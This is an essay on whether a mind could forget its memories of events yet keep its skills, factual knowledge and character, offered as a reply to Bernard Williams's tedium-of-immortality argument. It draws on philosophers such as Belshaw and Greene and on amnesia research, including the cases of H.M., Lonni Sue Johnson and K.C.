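# Separating memories of events from knowledge, skill and character: could a mind forget its experiences and stay itself?

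## The proposal to forget events and keep the rest

The best-known argument that an endless life would not be good for the person living it comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003). In his 1973 essay on "the Makropulos case", he claimed that such a life would sooner or later become unbearably boring. Some philosophers reply that forgetting could prevent the boredom. If a person lost her memories of particular events, such as evenings at the theatre, but kept her skills, knowledge and personality, she could see the same plays again and enjoy them as if they were new. This reply works only if a mind can lose its memories of events and keep the rest.

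Philosophers who side with Williams are nicknamed "immortality curmudgeons" in the literature. In *The (un)desirability of immortality*, Pereira and Timmerman separate two views a curmudgeon might hold. The milder view is that nobody has a self-interested reason to live forever, and the harsher one is that living forever would be bad for any creature like us. The forgetting proposal is an answer to both, so its defenders have to show that boredom is avoidable and that a person has some reason to want the life that avoids it.

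### Williams's dilemma

Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos is a singer who has been drinking an elixir of life for three hundred years. She is 342, but her body is still that of a 42-year-old. She is bored and cold, though nothing in particular has gone wrong for her, and she refuses the next dose and dies. Williams thought that everything that could happen to a woman of her character, and make sense to her, had already happened.

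As Greene (2017) reconstructs it in *Value in Very Long Lives*, the argument depends on character. Having a character means having lived through one range of experiences rather than another, and wanting to seek out some things rather than others. Both ranges are finite, so a person who keeps her character for long enough will get through everything that suits it, and after that she can only repeat herself. Greene points out that her life need not be infinite for this to happen, only long enough to exhaust those experiences.

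The obvious way to avoid running out is to change. Williams thought this failed too, because he held that a longer life worth wanting must offer some hope of satisfying the categorical desires a person has now. A categorical desire gives her a reason to go on living, unlike a desire she has only on the assumption that she will be alive anyway. Belshaw (2015), in *Immortality, Memory and Imagination*, gives the example of wanting steak for dinner tomorrow if he is alive. He would not endure pain to escape from terrorists for the sake of the steak, but he might do so to see *Hamlet*. A series of disconnected lives, each starting without memories of the one before, offers a person no hope of satisfying her present categorical desires, even if she is in some sense the person who lives those lives.

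Elina therefore faces a dilemma. If she stays as she is, she runs out of things that interest her. If she starts over as somebody with different concerns and no memory of her present ones, she has no reason now to drink the elixir.

Belshaw doubts that we can learn much about everyone else from Williams's invented woman, who gives up after three and a half centuries. He notes that her case is extreme, since plenty of people are bored without preferring death. He also thinks Williams considered a fixed character and an abrupt break but overlooked slow change, which most people's characters undergo over an ordinary lifetime. Slow change may well be a good answer to Williams, but the forgetting proposal is more ambitious, because its defenders can accept a fixed character and still deny that boredom follows.

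### Forgetting as a way out

Bruckner (2012), in *Against the Tedium of Immortality*, appealed to three human traits that he thought the discussion had neglected. Memory decays, so people can find entertainment and purpose in things they did long ago and have forgotten. Desires return after a rest, even when the person remembers satisfying them. And people keep inventing new pastimes, careers and ways of living. Only the decay of memory matters here, but it is easily confused with the return of desire. Someone who wants to go back to Venice after ten years, and remembers her first trip clearly, has regained the desire without forgetting the trip. The forgetting proposal is meant for cases where rest alone does not renew the desire.

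Belshaw, who credits Bruckner with a similar idea, starts from his own boredom at seeing *Hamlet* for the twentieth time. He argues that the boredom depends both on the nineteen earlier performances and on his remembering them in some detail. Without the memories, each performance would be new, as would Paris, Beethoven's Ninth, breakfast cereal and seminar discussions. But he does not want to remove all memories, because somebody with none would live too much in the moment, and he doubts that this is a life for a person at all. A little memory also often helps. A play can be richer the third time than the first because the earlier viewings still affect how we experience it.

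Belshaw proposes a partial and orderly loss of memory. A person might remember last year very well, ten years ago reasonably well, and a century ago not at all. He calls this a "moving envelope". Put simply, she always remembers about the last fifty years, the earliest of them most faintly. He applies the same limit to her ability to imagine her future. He uses this second limit to answer a different complaint, due mainly to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, that choices would stop mattering to people who had endless time to correct them.

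The person in the envelope knows that she has seen *Hamlet* hundreds of times but cannot remember doing so. Belshaw thinks that, because she is not deceived, his model avoids an objection many people have to the "experience machine", an imagined device that gives its user a delightful life made up of false beliefs. He also responds to the complaint that a bad memory is a handicap, and that cultivating one is a strange way to improve a life. He argues that we dislike having a bad memory largely because it puts us behind other people and because it fails unpredictably, so that we forget yesterday but remember some afternoon from childhood. An equal and regular loss for everybody would have neither fault. This seems right, though it leaves out the more ordinary regret of losing something one was fond of.

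Greene's version is the clearest of the three. He argues that any bad state of mind blamed on repetition depends on how repetitive a person's experiences seem to her, not on how repetitive they are. Experiences seem repetitive because we remember having had them before. A person may have eaten the same dish at the same table in a restaurant she likes, but if she doesn't remember it, the meal can still be fresh and exciting. So a person whose memories fade can repeat her experiences without tedium, and her character can stay the same.

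According to Greene, Williams missed this because he assumed that people who live very long remember very much. Williams described a society of such people as "a world of Bourbons, learning nothing and forgetting nothing", after the French royal house. The only forgetting he considered was a total loss of memory between one life and the next. Greene sees no reason why a longer life should bring a bigger memory. He adds, crediting an editor of the journal, that living forever without forgetting anything would probably require an infinitely large brain. If so, anyone with a finite brain who lives long enough will forget a great deal, whether or not she would choose to.

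Greene states that the model works only if a person's experiences are varied enough that she forgets each one before it repeats. As a rough calculation, let *R* be the time a person needs to get through everything that interests someone of her character, and let *W* be how far back she can remember events. If she goes through her interests in order and then begins again, each repeat comes *R* years after the last occurrence and will seem new to her as long as *R* is greater than *W*. Elina Makropulos took about three centuries to run out of interests, and in Belshaw's envelope nothing remains from a hundred years ago. With such a memory she would, at 342, have forgotten her first 240 years or so, and could start on them again. Greene is more cautious and suggests that people with natural memories keep close repetitions at least a few hundred years apart, which is about as long as Elina's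 interests lasted.

The sum assumes that memories disappear strictly in order of age. Gorman, in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, objects that human memory does not work like a disk that overwrites its oldest files when full. People remember the day they finished school but not what they did ten days later. The pursuits that absorb a person most may be the ones she is least likely to forget, in which case *W* is longest for the pursuits she most needs to forget quickly.

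Forgetting may also be unnecessary. Greene thinks that a technology good enough to keep people alive indefinitely could probably treat boredom directly, much as medication now treats anxiety and depression, and nobody supposes that those patients become different people. To rule this out, Williams would have to say that actually becoming bored with repetition is essential to a person's character, which Greene finds implausible. Some people seem content with the same walk, the same garden and the same glass of wine at sunset every day. Still, forgetting has one advantage over a cure for boredom, because it leaves the person's reactions unchanged. A woman who is easily bored by what she has seen before can keep that trait, since the things she has forgotten will seem new to her.

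### What would go and what would stay

The proposal that "memories" go and "the rest" stays is too vague to test. Psychologists divide long-term memory into several kinds, three of which matter most here.

**Episodic memory** is memory of a particular event in one's own past, with its time and place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) gives the example of remembering speaking at a conference in Budapest. Such recollection usually brings a sense of living through the event again.

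**Semantic memory** is knowledge of facts and meanings, such as knowing that Budapest is the capital of Hungary. A person can have this knowledge without remembering how she learned it.

**Procedural memory** consists of learned skills and habits, such as riding a bicycle. A person shows it through what she does rather than what she recollects. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives playing an instrument as another example, and notes that people generally learn such skills slowly, through practice, until using them takes little or no conscious effort.

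Semantic memory includes facts about one's own life as well as facts about the rest of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes somebody who knows that he visited the CN Tower in Toronto as a child, but only because his parents told him about it later. He knows this in the same way he knows facts about Hungary. Psychologists call factual knowledge about oneself *personal semantics*. It covers traits and roles ("I am shy", "I was a nurse") and repeated activities ("we used to go to the coast in August"). Belshaw's playgoer, who knows she has seen *Hamlet* hundreds of times but remembers none of the performances, has lost the episodic memories and kept the personal semantics.

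The proposal is to remove episodic memories and keep semantic memory, procedural memory and character. Our playgoer would forget her evening at the theatre, including that an actor forgot his lines and that a friend sat next to her. She would keep her English, her ear for verse and her taste for tragedy. She would also still know that Hamlet dies at the end, because that is a fact about the play and therefore semantic by the definitions above, so the ending would be unlikely to surprise her. Gorman's example of chess raises a similar difficulty. A player who forgets all her games and keeps all her skill may enjoy the next game, but she cannot enjoy learning chess a second time.

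The definitions are also tidier than memory itself. The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory in 1972, and according to *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum* he meant the distinction as a "pretheoretical" first step in organizing a young field's observations. Researchers have since treated it as a clean division. They now separate the two kinds along several dimensions, such as whether the content is perceptual or conceptual, whether it concerns one occasion or many, and whether it is peculiar to one person or shared by a culture. A memory can be episodic on some of these dimensions and semantic on others. For example, the memory of a family's yearly trip to the same beach is personal and full of sights and smells, as episodic memories are, but it covers many occasions, as semantic memories do. So although these terms let us state the forgetting proposal,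 the brain may not separate memories this way.

**Character** means a person's lasting values, concerns and personality traits, including what she cares about, what she would refuse to do, and whether she is patient, sociable or easily bored. This is a little narrower than Williams's use of the word, at least as Greene reads him, because Williams also counted the experiences that have made up a person's life as part of her character. Forgetting cannot change what has happened to her, but it might change how she is disposed to feel and act from now on. The proposal promises to preserve those dispositions.

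### Three ways of forgetting

Much of the disagreement over the proposal comes from people picturing different kinds of memory loss.

In a *full wipe*, a person loses all her memories of events at once. This is the case Williams considered and rejected. The next morning, no memory connects her with the day before, though her tastes and talents might.

*Gradual fading* slowly removes the oldest memories of events and leaves the recent ones. Bruckner, Belshaw and Greene all have something like this in mind, and it is close to what happens to people anyway. Each day the person remembers the day before, so she is never cut off from her past all at once. But the total loss is just as large in the end, as Greene acknowledges. The people in his imagined long life know that they will one day be unable to recall the details of how they now live or of the people they now care about.

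*Selective removal* means deleting chosen memories and keeping all the others. Gorman imagines a therapist offering a patient who can no longer enjoy anything a pill that erases part of his or her memory, so that the patient can enjoy old pleasures again. Gorman suspects that if the patient knows about the pill, the renewed pleasures may come to feel futile. A stronger pill could also erase the memory of having taken it, but this would make a larger break in the patient's mental life. The most absorbing experiences are the hardest to forget, and selective removal would solve this problem by deleting exactly those. But it also requires much more precision, since somebody who wants her evenings at *Hamlet* removed presumably does not want to lose the friend she met at one of them.

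### The argument in four premises

Greene comes closest to setting the argument out as a list, though none of these philosophers does so. The account below mainly follows his version because he wants to show that character need not drift over the centuries, while Belshaw is content for it to do so.

1. Repetition bores a person because she remembers the past occurrences.
2. Those memories can go while her knowledge and skills stay.
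3. Her values and personality rest on what stays.
4. A future with the same character but without the memories is one she has reason to want.

If all four are true, a person of fixed character could keep repeating the same finite set of experiences without tiring of them, and could look forward to doing so.

The claim that forgetting cures boredom depends on premise 1. If boredom had some source other than recollection, a person could lose every memory of the theatre and still be bored by a play. Premises 2 and 3 are that forgetting leaves the rest of the person intact. Knowledge and skill are treated separately from values and personality because one could survive without the other. Someone could conceivably wake with her languages and piano playing intact but no longer care about the things she used to love. She would then have escaped boredom by becoming somebody else, which Williams said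 she had no reason to want. Premise 4 concerns his demand about present aims. Even a perfectly preserved character might not be enough for a person who wants to finish a particular piece of work, or to stay married to a particular man, if she will remember neither the work nor the man.

The first three premises are at least partly factual. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about how minds store what they have learned, and people who have lost their memories of events through illness or injury provide some evidence about both. A question like premise 2 also arises for artificial neural networks, which acquire general abilities and memories of particular items from the same training, but an answer for networks would not settle the question for brains. Premise 4 requires a value judgment, because a person who fully understood how memory works, and so knew what she would lose, would still have to decide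 whether the life that remained was worth wanting.

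## Whether skills survive the loss of remembered events

The forgetting proposal depends on skills outlasting a person's memories of learning them. The best-known evidence that they can comes from Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until he died in 2008. He had epileptic seizures from the age of ten, and by 27 they kept him from working, even on high doses of medication. On 1 September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both his temporal lobes, including part of the hippocampus, a structure deep in each lobe. The seizures became less disabling, but H.M. could no longer remember what happened to him from day to day.

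Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, reported that H.M. did not recognise the hospital staff after his operation. Ten months after his family moved house, he still had not learned the new address. His mother had to tell him where to find the lawn mower, even if he had used it the day before. Half an hour after he once ate lunch with Brenda Milner, the psychologist who studied him, he could not remember having eaten at all. His IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation, but he scored 67 on a memory scale with the same average of 100.

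H.M.'s main trouble was that he could not form new memories, whereas the person in the forgetting proposal loses old ones. Researchers disagree about how many old ones he lost. Estimates from the 1950s put the gap at about three years before the operation, and later ones put it at eleven. Squire (2009), in *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*, reports that by the age of 76 he could not describe a single event from a specific time and place, and that his remaining memories of childhood were more like a set of facts. For instance, he knew that he had once had a birthday party but could not say where it was or who came (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026, *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*). Squire warns against reading too much into this, because scans from about the same time showed new damage in H.M.'s ageing brain. But the events that matter most to the question of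 skill are the practice sessions, and H.M. certainly forgot those.

### Drawing and reading in a mirror

In an experiment published in 1962, Milner asked H.M. to trace a five-pointed star with a double outline in pencil. He could see the star and his own hand only in a mirror, which makes the task awkward at first. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Memory* reports that he did thirty trials over three days. He got faster and made fewer errors, both within each day and from one day to the next. At the end he did not remember having done the task before. He still had the skill when researchers tested him again nearly a year later.

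Milner reported no comparison group, and on later motor tasks H.M. did worse than healthy people, though he kept improving. Larger studies make the result more secure. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 people with amnesia on rotor pursuit, in which a person tries to hold a stylus against a target on a turning disc. All 28 learned it normally, including people with damage to the inner temporal lobes and people with damage to a different region, the basal forebrain. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* (2015) reports that nine patients with that syndrome, another cause of severe amnesia, learned rotor pursuit as well as nine healthy people did, but that results across the whole range of motor tasks have varied.

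Researchers once thought that motor skills might be a special case in surviving amnesia. In 1980 Squire and the psychologist Neal Cohen tested this by asking people with amnesia to read mirror-reversed words, some repeated and others shown only once. The patients got faster at reading new words at the same rate as healthy people. This improvement must reflect a general skill, because they could not have memorised words they had not yet seen in the experiment. They gained less than healthy people from the repetition of particular words, which they remembered poorly. As Squire recounts, the result suggested a distinction between *declarative* memory, the conscious knowledge of facts and events, and *procedural* memory, the memory for skills.

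H.M.'s mother said that he did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting better at them. Improving at a familiar jigsaw presumably depends on remembering where particular pieces go, which is the kind of thing he could not retain.

### What can be inferred from a dissociation

Psychologists speak of a *dissociation* when damage removes one ability and leaves another. H.M.'s case is evidence that the tissue he lost is necessary for remembering new events but not for learning to trace a star in a mirror. But remembering a session might simply be harder than tracing, and a generally weakened memory might be enough only for the easier task. To rule this out, researchers look for a *double dissociation*, in which other patients have the opposite pattern. The review *Dynamic Hippocampal and Prefrontal Contributions to Memory Processes and Representations* (2017) describes this as the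 strongest evidence that studies of brain damage can offer. People with Huntington's disease come fairly close to having the opposite pattern to H.M. The disease damages the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and patients often have trouble learning rotor pursuit although they remember events better than he did.

But even a double dissociation does not show how the two abilities work together in a healthy brain. If people can learn a skill without the hippocampus, it does not follow that healthy people learn it that way. In healthy people the hippocampus is active while they learn complicated sequences of button presses, sometimes even when they have not noticed that there is a sequence. Valtonen, Gregory and colleagues (2014), in *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage*, cite such findings and conclude that the hippocampus and other parts of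 the brain probably both contribute when a musician learns a new piece.

The forgetting proposal requires that skills can survive without memories of events. It can still hold if the two normally help each other, unless the help is so great that only a poor remnant of the skill survives without it. Simple laboratory tasks cannot settle whether that is the case.

### Musicians with amnesia

Playing an instrument is a better test. A musician has to read pitch and rhythm and plan the next notes while playing the current ones in time. Valtonen and colleagues summarise two earlier cases. A violinist with presumed Alzheimer's disease learned a new song from sheet music in two sessions. A severely amnesic amateur saxophonist, SZ, could still sight-read and play in an orchestra. Over a hundred days of rehearsals, he improved modestly on two of the five aspects of playing that researchers rated. However,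 surviving hippocampal tissue may have helped both men learn.

Lonni Sue Johnson lost almost all her memories of events. She was a professional illustrator who drew covers for *The New Yorker*, played the viola in amateur orchestras and flew her own small planes. In December 2007, when she was 57, a viral infection of the brain destroyed nearly all of her hippocampus on both sides and damaged other parts of her temporal lobes, especially on the left. (Researchers found after H.M.'s death that he had kept about half of his hippocampus.) Gregory, McCloskey and Landau (2014), in *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia*, interviewed her for ninety minutes about her life before the illness. They asked about fifteen kinds of event, such as birthday parties and graduating from high school, and she could not recall a single specific occasion. She was unsure whether she had ever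 been married, though she had been for about ten years.

Johnson is much closer than H.M. to the person in the forgetting proposal, because she was already skilled when she lost her memories of a whole life's events. She still drew, and her drawings were recognisably hers. She rarely painted unless asked, and she now often built her pictures around word puzzles. She could play unfamiliar sheet music of easy to medium difficulty on the viola fluently and with expression, and her improvisations suited the style of the piece. Valtonen and colleagues could not determine whether she played as well as before.

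She had lost a great deal of knowledge about art and music. She could not name the composer of any of 61 extracts from famous classical pieces, and she did no better than chance when choosing from three names. Gregory and colleagues report that the cellist PM, another musician with amnesia, also had trouble recalling composers' names, though he could tell familiar classical pieces from unfamiliar ones about as well as other musicians.

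Johnson had lost many of the names used in musical notation but kept much of what a player needs to know to play. She correctly named only 4 of 26 key signatures (the sharps or flats at the start of a line of music), but correctly answered 11 of 14 questions about which notes a key signature makes sharp or flat. She named only half of the note durations, such as "quarter-note", but could say how many beats the note lasts for 10 of 12.

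Johnson could also improve with practice. Valtonen and colleagues had three new viola pieces composed, each about 248 notes long and closely matched for difficulty. Johnson practised two of them for about an hour each on the same day and played the third only in the tests, as a comparison. Before any practice, she played 29 per cent of the notes correctly at the required speed. Two weeks later, she played 70 per cent correctly in the practised pieces and 43 per cent in the comparison piece. Each time, she thought she was seeing the music for the first time, and nearly every time she made the same joke about the title.

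Six string players, who did not know which pieces she had practised, also rated the recordings. By their ratings, practice had improved her intonation and tone, but not clearly her rhythm. The experiment included no healthy violists for comparison, and they might have improved more. Still, Johnson learned these pieces quickly compared with other things she was taught. When researchers tried to teach her the names and products of six companies from their logos, she learned very little in 114 sessions totalling nearly thirty hours.

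These musicians had all played for many years, and *The neuroscience of music perception* (2025) raises the possibility that musical memory survives in such people because of lifelong training. If so, the results may not apply to beginners. This matters less for the forgetting proposal, because a person who has lived for three centuries will have practised what she cares about for a very long time.

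### Whether skill needs knowledge of facts

In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, the philosopher Jason Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer (2013) say they think many researchers have misread H.M.'s case. They point out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time he did the mirror task, and that he remembered them while he was drawing, though he forgot them afterwards. They cite an experiment from *Dissociating the memory systems mediating complex tool knowledge and skills*, in which Roy and Park (2010) taught an amnesic man, D.A., and a comparison group to use unfamiliar tools whose purpose nobody could guess by looking. D.A. improved from day to day, but only because the experimenters explained the tools to him again each day. Stanley and Krakauer observe that we would not call somebody a skilled tennis player if she had to be told before each match what a racket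 is and what the point of the game is.

They divide skill into knowing which action to choose and carrying it out smoothly and precisely, which they call *motor acuity*. In their view, H.M. improved only his acuity, which is no more a skill than a sharper eye for the slant of a line. A healthy person practising with the new tools would also notice things, such as a posture that works better, and build on them the next day, which H.M. could not do. His failure to learn the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs according to rules, fits this view. For years researchers believed that people with his kind of amnesia could learn the puzzle, but later tests showed that H.M. could not.

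Stanley and Krakauer also have a more general argument that does not depend on amnesia. Skilled people can make mistakes on purpose. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example was a clown who trips as clumsy people do, but deliberately and at the right moment. So people control their skills, and to control a skill they must know what they could do to begin using it. An archer knows that she can start by fitting an arrow to the bow, which is knowledge of a fact even if she never says it.

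Stanley and Krakauer answer the objection that many experts cannot explain what they do by arguing that a person can know a fact without being able to put it into words. A punch-drunk boxer who cannot describe how to fight a left-hander can still swing his fists and say "this is how". This reply makes their position easier to defend, but somewhat weakens it as an objection to the forgetting proposal. If such unspoken knowledge counts as knowledge of facts, skill may require knowing facts without requiring the conscious, reportable kind of memory that H.M. and Johnson lost.

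The best reply in defence of preserved skill is that H.M. and D.A. were learning something new, and needed daily instruction because they could not retain the previous day's. Someone who learned tennis forty years ago is in a different position. Johnson understood musical notation without difficulty and did not need to be taught again how to play from it. Valtonen and colleagues add that her improvement is unlikely to have been mere acuity, because the pieces combined familiar finger movements in new orders, and her pauses and breakdowns in the beat came from the effort of reading and planning. If they are right, practice can improve the more intellectual side of a skill even in someone who remembers none of the practice.

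I would not push this reply too far, because the sheet music showed Johnson what to play next at every moment, partly filling the role that spoken instructions had for H.M. Learning a piece by heart, or working out a better fingering and remembering to use it, would be a harder test. It is also unclear whether acuity is the right description of what H.M. learned. Another candidate is the automatic correction people make when something distorts their view of their own movements, but *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* (2021) reports that this process works against performance in mirror tasks even after a few days of practice, so how H.M. learned to trace the star is still somewhat puzzling.

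### How much of a skill is procedural

Researchers later tested Johnson on facts related to four of her old skills: art, music, flying and driving. She had kept much of this knowledge despite her other losses. The flying test measured what she knew, not whether she could still land a plane. The finding supports Stanley and Krakauer, since it suggests that skills involve knowledge of facts. It also favors the forgetting proposal, because she kept those facts after losing her memories of the events in which she learned them.

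"Procedural memory" covers only part of what a person wants to keep when she hopes to keep her skills. Suppose that Elina Makropulos, the singer in Williams's example, forgot her first two centuries on the stage. The evidence from amnesia gives her good reason to expect that she would keep her breath control and her ability to read a score. But she would also want to know her roles and the languages she sings them in, and to judge which parts suit her voice. Most of this is factual knowledge, which the proposal is meant to preserve separately from skill.

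Some of her expertise might rest on single occasions, such as the night she took an aria too fast and ran out of breath. A general lesson she drew from that night could remain after the memory had gone, but if she had drawn none and relied on recalling the night itself, she would lose something useful. Stanley and Krakauer make a related point about chess players, whose decisions draw on earlier games as well as on the rules.

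A person whose memories fade only after fifty years would at least avoid H.M.'s worst difficulty, which was that he could not build on yesterday's practice because he did not remember it. She could still notice and correct her mistakes in the ordinary way. Whether she could keep the rest of her expertise depends on how well factual knowledge survives.

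## Whether factual knowledge survives the loss of remembered events

Everybody remembers some facts after forgetting how they learned them, but the forgetting proposal requires this on a much larger scale. A person who lost all her memories of events, or all those more than fifty years old, would have to keep nearly everything she knew, including her languages and what she knew about plays, music and her friends.

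### Knowing and re-experiencing

Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory after organising a conference in Pittsburgh in 1971, where several speakers described what they called semantic memory. Renoult and Rugg, in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, report that the talks left him in "deep puzzlement", because this new field seemed to be about understanding language and to have little to do with remembering events. In his 1972 chapter he defined episodic memory by its content, as information about dated events, and semantic memory as a "mental thesaurus" of words, concepts and rules. He thought people forget facts less readily than events. Even then he held that the two kinds of memory overlap and interact.

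Tulving later changed most of this. In 1983 he proposed that episodic and semantic memory were separate systems, each able to work without the other, and he widened semantic memory from language to knowledge of the world in general. In 1985 he distinguished the awareness that comes with recalling a fact, which he called *noetic* (knowing), from the awareness that comes with recollecting an event, which he called *autonoetic* (self-knowing) because the person feels that she is going back to something she lived through. He also proposed a simple test in which people who recognise a word from a list they studied say whether they remember seeing it there or just know that it was on the list.

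The revision affects which memories the forgetting proposal would remove. Under the 1972 definition, the details of one evening at the theatre are episodic because they concern a dated event. Under the 1985 definition, a playgoer could lose every episodic memory and still know that the lead actor forgot his lines on a certain Tuesday, as long as she knew it the way she knows history. The proposal is presumably meant to remove most details of that kind too, so the feeling of re-experiencing is too narrow a test for what to remove.

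De Brigard, in *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, questions whether that feeling is essential to episodic memory and argues that the concept of autonoetic consciousness lacks validity. Renoult and Rugg cite people with damage to the side of the parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, who judge their memories as accurately as before but with less confidence. In them, the information seems to have survived better than the sense of remembering it.

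### A man who kept his facts

In 1958, after examining many patients, the UCLA neurologist Nielsen reported that people can lose their memories of life experiences but keep the knowledge they acquired by study, or the reverse. Hardly anybody noticed his report, according to Tulving's *Episodic Memory* (2002). H.M., whose case shaped how researchers thought about amnesia for decades, had trouble remembering both new facts and new events.

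The patient who did most to change this was K.C., a man from the Toronto area who had a motorcycle accident in 1981, at age 30. *Memory as Social Glue*, a study of close relationships in people with amnesia, reports that he lost nearly all of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain and had damage to many other regions.

His intelligence and language stayed normal, and he could still play the organ, chess and card games. He knew about as much mathematics, history and geography as other people with his schooling.

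He also kept many facts about his own life. He knew his date of birth, the address of his first home, and the make and colour of a car he had once owned. He knew that his parents had a summer cottage where he had spent a lot of time, could find it on a map, and could say how long the drive took in weekend traffic. But he could not recall a single visit, or any other event from his life, whether it had happened once or many times. Events did not seem familiar even when other people described them to him in detail. He could not imagine his future either, and could not say what he might do later that day.

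An obvious objection is that K.C. may simply have kept whatever he had rehearsed most, since people use their knowledge of geography or their own address again and again, while most events happen once. *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum* describes a related view held by the psychologist Fergus Craik, that specific information is fragile whatever its kind, so people lose names as easily as particular events. Tulving replied that K.C. could still explain the difference between stalactites and stalagmites, which he is unlikely to have rehearsed much. Yet he had forgotten being evacuated from his home for days, with tens of thousands of others, after a train carrying deadly chemicals derailed nearby. Tulving conceded that rehearsal remained a logically possible explanation.

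He and his colleagues then taught K.C. new material so that they could control how often he saw it. In one experiment, K.C. studied 64 three-word sentences, such as "student withdrew innuendo", and later tried to fill in a missing word. In another, he learned 96 joking definitions, such as "performs a daily massage" for a toothbrush. K.C. learned slowly, but he mastered a substantial part of the material and retained it for weeks and months, even though he had seen each item for only a few seconds at a time. He could not recall any of his visits to the laboratory, which had each lasted for hours.

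Larry Squire and Stuart Zola suggested instead that people with amnesia may learn facts with the help of a small remnant of episodic memory that tests fail to detect. This objection is hard to rule out, but it concerns learning new facts. The forgetting proposal depends more on keeping old ones, which K.C. did well.

Lonni Sue Johnson, the illustrator and violist, kept much less of her general knowledge, perhaps because her infection had damaged so much tissue outside the hippocampus. Tulving argued that most brain injuries affect several kinds of memory because their networks are widespread and interconnected, so a rare clean case is more informative than many mixed ones. It is hard to see how an injury could remove all of a man's memories of events but spare his knowledge of facts if the two were not separable in the healthy brain. Tulving admitted that this argument is weakened because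 few researchers ever meet such patients, and the rest can easily doubt the reports.

### Children who could not remember their lessons

K.C. had acquired his general knowledge before his brain was damaged. Vargha-Khadem and colleagues (1997), in *Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory*, described three young people who suffered brain damage early in life, one at birth, one by the age of four and one at nine. Scans showed damage to the hippocampus on both sides in all three. They had severe amnesia for everyday events, yet they all went to mainstream schools, learned to speak, read and write competently, and had factual knowledge in the low average to average range.

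Tulving and Markowitsch (1998) took this as evidence that people can acquire facts without episodic memory. Squire and Zola applied their objection here too, since a trace of memory for lessons might have been enough to learn the facts. More than twenty years after the first report, *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) still described relatively preserved factual knowledge as typical of the condition.

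Their knowledge may be less normal than school results and standard tests suggest. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Anna Blumenthal and her team studied two patients, one with hippocampal damage, and questioned whether knowledge of words develops independently of memory for events. Klooster and Duff reported similar evidence in 2015 from people whose hippocampal amnesia began in adulthood. These people knew less about familiar words than healthy people, even words they had learned long before. A patient might define "lemon" correctly and still have less to say about lemons than most people.

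This is a worry for the proposal, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. A patient with a damaged hippocampus has lost old memories and much of her ability to add to what she knows. Her knowledge of words may be thin because she has not enriched it with new encounters for years. Somebody in Belshaw's moving envelope has a working hippocampus and can keep enriching their knowledge of lemons by encountering them. We cannot tell from the patients' results whether losing old memories would have thinned their knowledge if the hippocampus had been healthy.

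### When the facts go first

Semantic dementia largely shows the opposite pattern. It usually begins at a younger age than Alzheimer's disease and starts in the anterior temporal lobe, the front of the lobe that contains the hippocampus. According to Tibon, Greve and colleagues (2026), in *Neural activations and representations during episodic versus semantic memory retrieval*, patients usually lose knowledge of what things are, whether they meet them as words, pictures or sounds, while their memory for events seems relatively spared until later. Early Alzheimer's disease typically harms memory for events first and general knowledge later. This double dissociation makes it unlikely that facts survive in amnesia merely because they are easier to remember.

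Memories of events are only "relatively spared" in semantic dementia. Renoult and Rugg note that people with the condition have trouble imagining new events in detail, apparently because general knowledge provides a framework for constructing them. Tulving believed that episodic memory evolved out of semantic memory and still depends on it. If so, removing memories of events while keeping facts should be easier than the reverse, which suits the forgetting proposal. But semantic dementia only partly fits Tulving's view, since one might expect patients to lose their memories of events about as fast as their general knowledge, and they lose them more slowly.

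### Facts about oneself and events that repeat

The cases so far contrast school knowledge with single events. Much of what people know about their own lives is personal semantics, which does not fit neatly into either group. For *The shared and unique neural correlates of personal semantic, general semantic, and episodic memory*, Tanguay, Palombo and colleagues (2023) scanned 48 people while they judged whether sentences were true. Each of 70 main clauses appeared in four versions, such as "Most people wear jeans" (a general fact), "Sometimes I wear jeans" (a fact about oneself), "When at work, I have worn jeans" (a repeated event) and "Yesterday, I wore jeans" (a unique event).

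All four kinds of sentence engaged a common network of brain regions. Within much of it, activity rose from general facts to personal facts, then to repeated events and finally to unique events. The researchers tested whether activity rose in equal steps, or stayed level across both kinds of fact and then jumped for both kinds of event. Both patterns fitted, with the steps accounting for 49 per cent of the covariance in the analysis and the jump for 51 per cent. These similar shares are not very surprising, because the two patterns correlate at about 0.9. In several regions, including the left hippocampus, the largest increase came between personal facts and repeated events.

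A separate group of 106 people did the same task without a scanner and rated what came to mind. Repeated events called up scenes about as often as unique events did, and more often than either kind of fact. Brain damage seems to separate events from facts in roughly the same way. Tanguay and colleagues cite a review of amnesia in which patients often lost unique and repeated events together but tended to keep facts about the world and themselves. K.C., for example, knew that he had often been to the cottage but could not picture a typical visit.

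Memories of repeated events also vary in how much they draw on general knowledge. Bontkes, Palombo and Rubínová (2025), in *Similarity is associated with where repeated-event memories fall on the semantic–episodic continuum*, asked students to describe three activities they did regularly, such as going to the gym. The students rated how alike the occasions were, how far they had relied on general knowledge when recalling them, and how far they had pictured one particular occasion. In studies of 97 and 419 people, those who rated the occasions as more alike tended to report relying more on general knowledge. The correlation was 0.23 in both, so similarity accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation. Reliance on a single occasion fell slightly as similarity rose, though this was clear only in the larger study. These ratings are self-reports, and the correlations cannot show that similarity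 caused the difference.

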